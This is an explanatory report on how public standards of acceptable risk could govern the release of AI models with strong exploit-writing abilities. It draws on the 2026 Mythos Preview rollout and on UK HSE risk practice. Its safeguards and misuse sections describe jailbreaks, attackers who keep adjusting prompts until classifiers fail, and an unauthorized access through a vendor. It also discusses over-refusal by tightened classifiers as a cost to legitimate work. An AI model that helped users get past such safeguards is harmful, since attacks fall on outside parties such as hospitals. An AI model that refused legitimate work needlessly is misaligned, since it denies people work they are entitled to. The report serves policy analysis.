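# Public standards for acceptable risk from releasing dual-use AI capabilities

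## Dual-use AI capabilities and the decision to release them

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used to protect or to harm. The clearest example is finding flaws in software, which helps programmers repair them but also helps attackers exploit them. Once a company has trained a model with such a capability, someone has to decide who may use the model and how much risk of misuse to accept for its benefits. In 2026 the developer usually made that decision, sometimes under pressure from the US government, and had no published standard of acceptable risk to meet.

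### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The question became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, a US AI developer, announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to search for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

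Holding back a finished model was rare. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, counted one precedent, the text generator GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld at first out of general caution because it did not know what the model might do. Anthropic had a specific worry about its own model, which was skilled at writing exploits. An exploit is working code that turns a vulnerability, or weakness in a program, into an attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout.

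The best-known figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway on 29 more attempts. The team also ran both models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

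Cost and required skill matter as much as the scores because they affect how many people could mount an attack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found the flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit by morning.

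Carlini and colleagues did not train the model for these abilities. They attribute them to general gains in coding and reasoning, which they say made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If they are right, a developer will find it hard to keep the first ability without the second, and much of the control has to come from deciding who uses the model and which requests it answers.

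The Firefox figure of 181 successful attempts should be discounted somewhat. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has already broken into part of the program. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs, both since patched, so the number of distinct ways in was far smaller than 181. With those two bugs removed, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably.

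Outsiders could not check most of the other findings in April, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed and Anthropic would not publish the details of open flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to being asked to trust Anthropic without those details, and flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Later evidence on severity gives him some support. Anthropic had reported in April that reviewers it hired gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. By September, Garrity (2026) could compare the model's ratings with the software maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability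 data, but he took the figures from Anthropic's public ledger.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides independent evidence on the model's ability to carry out attacks. The institute reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours and that no earlier model had completed. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

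Exercises like these are called capability evaluations. Testers give a model tasks and measure what it can do under test conditions. Estimating harm from the results requires further assumptions about who would get the model, what they would attempt and how well their targets would withstand an attack.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A developer that wants to offer such a model more widely adds safeguards to hinder misuse. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several that work together. The company trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Separate classifiers check the output as the model produces it, and in riskier cases a larger model reviews the conversation before the user sees an answer. Flagged activity can trigger a review of the whole account, since a single question from a criminal may look just like one from a security researcher.

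Dual-use requests are difficult mainly because harmful ones resemble legitimate ones. Anthropic sorts them into three groups. The first, which includes building computer worms, almost never has a benign purpose. The second, which includes writing exploits, is sometimes legitimate but could do great harm. The third, which includes searching for vulnerabilities, is mostly legitimate. Anthropic monitored all three groups for the Glasswing partners but blocked none. It planned to block the first group, and in most cases the second, for models on general release.

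A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It concedes that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible. To compensate, it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are likely harmless, so legitimate users get more refusals.

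### The steps of release

Release means any step that widens who can use a model. There are four main steps, and the developer's control shrinks at each.

The first stage of release is internal use, when the developer knows every user and can stop all use at once. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

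Trusted access means giving vetted partners a model, or functions of it, that the general public does not get. The developer picks the users, limits by contract what they may do, monitors them and can cut them off. However, this approach depends on other organisations' security. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got into Anthropic's Mythos model without permission through one of the company's vendors. The exposure grows with the number of partners. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that by early June Anthropic had gone from about 40 partner organisations to around 200, reportedly in more than 15 countries. OpenAI was running a similar scheme that gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

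A developer that offers public access mostly stops choosing its users and relies on safeguards instead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Glasswing partners received the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. Because the model still runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners operate, the developer can tighten a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back an exploit that a user has already obtained. Anthropic withdrew the model three days after the public release, when the US government imposed export controls.

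The last step is to publish the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with a model in January 2025. Copies then run on other people's machines, where the developer cannot monitor use or stop anyone from removing the model's refusals. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw such a model afterwards. A company that misjudges the risk at an earlier step can pull back, at some loss, but it has to judge the risk correctly before it publishes the weights.

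### Who chose the level of risk

Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview because of what the model could do to the world's software, though neither the law nor the company's own rules required it to. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risk. The assessment under that policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

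The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, including risks to public safety and security. But according to Just Security's analysis of the governance gap, neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how much developers must reduce these risks, how they should do it, or how anyone would measure the reduction. The same analysis finds that California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, due to take effect in January 2027, require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a release or demand particular safeguards. These laws therefore leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone who might suffer an attack, including hospitals and schools that have no part in the decision.

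Just Security called Anthropic's choice reasonable but raised concerns about the next company's. Its April argument that no government could have stopped Anthropic from choosing a wide release was too strong, at least for the United States, where the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models within two months. The export controls showed that the government could intervene, but they did not set a standard for what level of risk would bring the same treatment for other developers.

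The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and its judgments that the safeguards were inadequate in May and strong enough in June may well both have been correct. But "strong enough" had no public definition in either month, so outsiders could not tell how far the safeguards fell short in May or by how much they passed in June.

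Restricting a model's release can also cause harm, because defenders without access must wait while others use it to search their own code for flaws. Critics argued that limiting access to a handful of US firms concentrated the capability there and left everyone else's systems exposed, according to American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough*. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. A developer can therefore set the acceptable level of risk too low as well as too high, and in both cases much of the harm falls on outsiders.

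Setting a public standard for acceptable risk raises four questions. The first is what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic's system card grades catastrophic risk in phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which another company could interpret quite differently. The second is how to measure the risk, since a count of 181 exploits in a test does not by itself establish the likelihood of harm. The third is whether developers, a regulator, a standards body or a legislature should set the level. The fourth is whether developers would still decide who gets access if a public body set the level, or whether the regulator would.

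Governments and companies met these questions repeatedly during 2026, mostly one model at a time:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 2 June: President Trump signed the order in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a classified capability threshold and voluntary early access for the government.
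- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic suspended both for all users.
- 26 June: OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
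- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the government lifted the export controls.
- 8 July: Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on GPT-5.6, while a White House official disputed that the government had given any approval.
- 3 August: The White House had finished its framework for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), with the threshold classified.
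- 6 August: The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).
- 10 August: OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "critical" cyber level in its own policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- 4 September: OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra despite its own warning about the model's hacking ability, reported Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.
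- 6 October: Anthropic expanded its programme for vetted security professionals and divided it into three levels of access.

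## What acceptable risk means and how other industries set it

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners can kill people who had no say in their operation. Regulators of these industries have spent decades deciding how much of that risk to allow, and some have published their conclusions. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, has explained its reasoning at unusual length.

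Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations in 1988, prompted by Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry he led into the Sizewell B station. Layfield complained that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. By HSE's account, he recommended that it publish the guidelines and thought that public opinion should underlie them. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the guidelines to other industries, and HSE inspectors still use that approach.

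The scheme starts by distinguishing hazard from risk. A hazard is something's potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that someone suffers that harm. An AI model's skill at writing exploits is therefore a hazard.

### Acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable risk

HSE divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is so high that the regulator rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that the regulator does not usually ask for further reduction. Tolerable risks fall between these two, and society lives with them in return for some benefit, provided that the operator assesses them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically. Some of the people exposed to a tolerable risk might still refuse it if asked.

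The standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, derives from a 1974 British law on health and safety at work. In practice, the operator has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn Health and Safety Executive guide for inspectors of major chemical sites. The burden of justification therefore falls on whoever creates the risk, and cost is a good enough reason not to do more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

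Operators must also follow established good practice, whatever their own estimate of the risk. This rule prevents them from using an optimistic estimate to justify skipping a standard precaution.

For an individual's risk of death in a year, HSE gives three figures:

- 1 in 1,000 is the limit of what is tolerable for workers.
- 1 in 10,000 is the limit for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society".
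- 1 in a million, for both groups, is the level below which a risk is broadly acceptable.

The two upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, so most industries stay well below them. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000. The lowest figure, one in a million a year, is based on how little it adds to people's risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. HSE calls all three figures guidelines to apply with common sense.

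### Societal risk and the frequency-number curve

A risk can be small for each person but still worry a whole country because it could kill many people at once. HSE calls the chance of such an event societal risk. Its broader term, societal concern, also covers effects such as public outcry and loss of trust in the regulator.

Regulators plot societal risk on a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are expected. HSE sets a limit at one point on the graph, where it considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people have an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year.

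That figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The figure therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warned that it might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

The inspectors' guide extended the point into a line by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit is then 0.01 divided by N, which gives 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths and 1 in 20,000 for 200. Take an invented site with three possible accidents, and count how often each would happen in 100,000 years:

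| Deaths in the accident (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths | Limit for N or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 68 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The site meets the published criterion for 50 deaths, with a frequency of 18 against a limit of 20, but it fails the extended line for 200 deaths. The three accidents together would kill 0.026 people a year on average. If 10,000 people live nearby and share the danger equally, each resident's annual risk is about 2.6 in a million. That is far below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so a regulator that looked only at individual risk would miss the site's failure at 200 deaths.

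The same site shows how the cost test works. Suppose the operator reduces the frequency of the worst accident to 5 in 100,000 years, exactly at the limit, and could halve it again with another safety system. That system would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over 20 years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the benefit £165,000. The guide mentioned a suggested multiplier of up to 10 for risks close to the limit. With a multiplier of 10, the operator would have to pay for a £1 million system but could refuse a £3 million one.

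In practice, societal limits had less force than this arithmetic suggests. According to the guide, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. The agency's documents are also unclear on whether one accident with 200 deaths should count for more than 200 accidents with one death each. Legal advice quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* held that judgments about cost should take into account large numbers of people dying at once. But according to the inspectors' guide, research had cast doubt on formulas that give large accidents extra weight.

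### Nuclear and aviation targets

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to the other risks people face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should likewise not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The justification is that a plant that meets these goals adds almost nothing to the risks its neighbours already face.

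Engineers estimate such small risks by listing the failures that could start an accident, tracing each one through the plant's safety systems, and combining the probabilities, because nobody can verify the risks by counting deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the US regulator uses its goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. An error in one plant's estimate matters less for this purpose than it would if the regulator passed or failed each plant on its own number.

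Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The limit applies to each type of failure separately, and regulators derived it fairly roughly. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators aimed for one system-caused accident in ten million hours. They then arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure, and divided the allowance equally among them.

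A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers cannot test for the target directly either. Instead, they measure how often components fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is invalid if a single fault can disable both systems, so engineers put much of their effort into ruling out shared causes.

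Britain's nuclear industry shows how a risk limit can become stricter in use. The nuclear regulator combined HSE's one-in-a-million figure with the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation raises a person's risk of death by 5 percentage points, which gave a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts for people living near a site. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the figure was meant to tell inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements, but companies and regulators came to treat it as a target. A 2006 update lowered the dose targets because the industry's average doses had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. The Taskforce says ALARP at times works like a ratchet. The government had asked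 the Taskforce to modernise nuclear regulation, which gave it a reason to look for excess, but the dose calculation is easy to check.

Thirty-eight years after the first guidelines, Britain is still working out how to apply them, and even the terms are disputed. A Supreme Court judge called "gross disproportion" an unjustified gloss on the statute, which requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable, and lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation and to have an expert panel clarify by June what counts as tolerable in the nuclear sector, while leaving HSE's framework unchanged. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90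 days late.

### Ways to choose the level

Engineers can estimate how large a risk is, but their estimates don't settle how much risk a regulator should allow. One way to set a limit is to look at the risks people already accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when someone else imposes them. This method, known as revealed preference, assumes that people's behaviour reflects an informed choice, but they may not know the risk or may have no affordable alternative. The Canvey Island figure has the same weakness, since the plants were already there when Parliament discussed them.

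In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept, a method known as expressed preference. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society has already struck an acceptable balance. But they would tolerate more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Survey respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up, and their answers can shift with the wording and with what they know. This sample was also only 76 people from one organisation, so it does not represent the public.

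Cost-benefit analysis judges risk without opinion polls, by comparing the price of safety measures with a price put on the deaths they prevent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) objects that this method sets no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough activity could justify almost any danger to the people near it. The method also leaves out the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable. HSE therefore weighs costs against benefits mainly for risks below the unacceptable region, and within that region relies on a principle of equity, that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of protection.

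The fourth method, comparison with existing risks, produced the US nuclear goals and HSE's one-in-a-million figure. Its main difficulty is that people object more to some risks than to others that are equally likely. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still kept up enforcement and publicity, because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks and endangered their tenants, who were often young. The risk also fell unevenly, which the average did not show. Comparison can also miss cumulative risk, since a hundred new hazards could each look trivial beside the background risk and still add up to a serious one.

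### What carries over to AI misuse

All these methods were developed for accidents, but misuse of an AI model involves people who are trying to cause harm and who look for the weakest safeguard. This undermines the aviation style of calculation, which multiplies the failure probabilities of independent protections. An attacker who gets past a model's refusals can keep adjusting the same prompt until it also gets past the classifier. A jailbreak can also spread, so a safeguard that failed once in 100,000 attempts last week may fail nearly every time this week. A failure rate measured before release therefore stays accurate for a much shorter time than one for a pump or a wing.

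Older risk practice can still accommodate deliberate misuse. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects companies to consider outside events that they cannot control but whose consequences they can mitigate, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Criminal use of a model that writes working exploits is plainly foreseeable, so a developer could not fairly leave it out of a risk assessment on the grounds that the criminal is to blame.

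The shortage of failure statistics is a harder problem. Aviation regulators could start from a known accident rate, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. HSE has faced a similar problem with toxic substances, because it often could not tell how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma. For some of the most dangerous substances, it set a maximum exposure at the level that the most difficult workplace could reasonably achieve, and required employers to go lower where they could. Inspectors could then enforce a measurable limit without knowing the exact risk. A limit on a model's tested capabilities, or on how often its safeguards fail in testing, would work similarly but, as with HSE's limits, nobody could say how much harm it allowed.

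When harms are correlated, it matters what a limit applies to. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year covers one site, so a country with 100 sites exactly at the limit could expect such an accident about every 50 years. The harm from most industrial accidents also stays near the site, whereas attackers everywhere can use the same AI model at once, and a single flaw in common software can expose thousands of organisations on the same day. If a regulator set the risk allowance per model, a developer could multiply its total by releasing more models. Setting it per company would let the total for society grow with every new competitor. HSE dealt with a similar problem by treating a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity. For AI, a regulator might need to fix the total for society first and then divide it, much as the aviation regulators divided theirs among types of failure.

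People who live beside a chemical plant rarely agreed to the danger, which is one reason the risk limit for them is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. But they usually live under the same government as the plant's owners, and in the Canvey Island case ministers answered to Parliament for the decision. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack may be in a country whose government had no part in the decision to release the model. HSE defines tolerable risk by the willingness of "society as a whole" to live with it, and no single body can represent that society when a model is available worldwide.

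The familiar figures of 1 in 5,000 and one in a billion therefore transfer poorly to AI misuse. Neither is based on evidence about it, and a developer that claimed to meet either would mostly be reporting its own assumptions. The F-N curve is still a useful way to state a limit, using financial loss instead of deaths if necessary, but for now nobody can place a real model on it with much confidence.

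HSE's procedure transfers to AI better than its figures do, because much of it works without a precise probability. A regulator could still declare some risks unacceptable whatever the benefit, and require good practice regardless of a company's own risk estimate. Before each release, it could also ask the developer the two ALARP questions: whether it could do more to reduce the risk, such as starting with fewer users or tightening its classifiers, and if so, why it has not. To justify not taking a measure, the developer would have to show that the expense and any legitimate work blocked would be out of proportion to the reduction in risk. If blocked work were not counted, AI regulation could easily develop the ratchet that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found in reactor safety, with each round of refusals becoming the minimum for the next.

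HSE applies a stricter test to proposed housing near a chemical plant than to existing housing, because refusing permission costs little compared with making an established site safer. The same reasoning supports a stricter test before a model is released than afterwards, especially for open weights, which a developer cannot recall.

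## Thresholds of harm, risk and capability

The Canvey Island limit combines a number of deaths (50) with a frequency (1 in 5,000 a year). Rules for AI often set a harm line, which states the severity of an outcome, such as a number of deaths, without a probability. A risk threshold, such as the Canvey Island limit, limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. A capability threshold specifies an ability or test result, and a developer must take stricter measures once its model reaches it.

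### The line at 50 casualties or $1 billion

The best-known harm threshold for AI is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. California's law on frontier AI uses this threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does too, but it counts only deaths rather than deaths and serious injuries. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will materially contribute to such an incident.

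A harm line helps a developer choose which scenarios to study, but it does not set how much risk is too much. One model might have a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to an incident above the line within a year, and another a 1 in 10 million chance. The harm line cannot distinguish between them because the outcome would be equally bad in both cases. Under OpenAI's definition, that distinction would have to depend on the word "material", which the definition does not quantify.

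The threshold also applies only to single incidents, which matters especially for cybercrime. If a model helped criminals carry out 500 attacks that each caused $10 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold in the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $10 billion in damage would be ten times the threshold in the company's legal document but far below the one in this policy. OpenAI says that it also guards against lesser harms, and that the high threshold is meant to give the worst risks the attention they deserve.

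### From a tolerable probability to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A regulator or company states the risk it will tolerate, maps the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit with given safeguards in place.

Stating a tolerable risk requires several decisions, including which kinds of accident the limit covers and over what period. A limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would not cover harm from a biological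 weapon that took several years to develop.

For existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds. They would state this limit in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The right baseline for measuring the added risk is less clear. If a company may include in the baseline the models it expects its rivals to release, every company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

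Standards from other industries are little help in choosing a numerical threshold for acceptable AI risk. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

Made-up figures show how the derivation works. Suppose a regulator decides that a release may add at most 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Analysts expect 200 criminal groups a year to try to use the model for such an attack, and think none of them could manage it otherwise. They also think that 1 in 100 working attacks would do that much damage before defenders contained it. The limit therefore leaves room for one working attack every ten years. How capable the model may be then depends on how many groups get past its safeguards:

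| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | Groups with full use of the model in a year | Highest tolerable success rate per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 1% |
| All of them | 200 | 0.05% |

The success rate is the chance that a group with full use of the model produces a working attack within the year. To set a capability threshold, testers would still have to find a test score that corresponds to this rate. A model with a success rate of 5% would be within the limit under the strongest safeguards but five times over it under the weaker ones, so a capability threshold is of little use unless it specifies the safeguards. The bottom row applies to open weights.

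The answer depends on the guesses behind it. If 1 in 10 working attacks did over $1 billion in damage instead of 1 in 100, every success rate in the table would have to fall tenfold. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 most companies avoided this difficulty by mainly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when attackers cannot get the model or defenders have improved. It also leaves the company unable to say what level of risk its threshold allows.

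### Which threshold should decide

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, so a company cannot satisfy one by controlling a capability that turns out not to matter. They also put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, which helps a company divide its safety spending sensibly. A company that names its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A regulator that sets only the limit leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, but it then has to check every company's risk estimate and may need to make its own.

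Those estimates are the weak point, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's vulnerabilities. To counter companies' temptation to produce low figures, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step towards the harm, so that none of them controls the final number.

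Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to be held responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the same problem arises whenever blame is assigned under the law, which handles it by limiting which effects count. A risk threshold could similarly be limited to large single events for which no downstream company could be held responsible. They concede that people will disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but point out that companies already decide this implicitly each time they release a model.

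Capability thresholds are easier to apply because testers can examine a model directly. However, the risk can change while the model stays the same, because it also depends on the number of attackers and the state of the defences. A company that sets separate thresholds for different abilities may also unintentionally allow quite different levels of risk.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a cruder measure. Developers know it early, which makes it a useful first filter. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. But computation is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would not use it to decide whether to release a model.

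They advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Until then, a company whose risk estimate exceeds the threshold could be required to run more tests or notify its board or regulator, but the release would not be blocked automatically.

This advice was sensible in 2024, when three companies had published capability thresholds and no regulator used them. But the US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified capability threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six companies. More importantly, models have begun to reach the thresholds, and telling when they have done so has proved harder than expected. Capability is still easier to measure than risk, but by a smaller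 margin than it seemed.

### How companies define cyber thresholds

The report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, shows that the companies agree on two warning signs. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The other is a model that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, as a major step up.

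The companies' thresholds agree only loosely. Amazon's covers help given to a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while one of Microsoft's covers help given to a low-skilled attacker. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched company network. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the threshold includes no figure for either.

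The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significant" help means, or what counts as state-of-the-art security in a target. Two companies could test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own policy. Most of the frameworks also barely address skilled, well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups, who may need less help from a model but can do the most damage with it.

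OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at High, and also during development for models at Critical, whether or not it plans to release them.

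Anthropic used to rely on similar if-then rules, which required it to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

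Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act once a threshold was crossed, and its own uncertainty weakened its case. It also doubted that one company could meet the requirements it had in mind for more capable models. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

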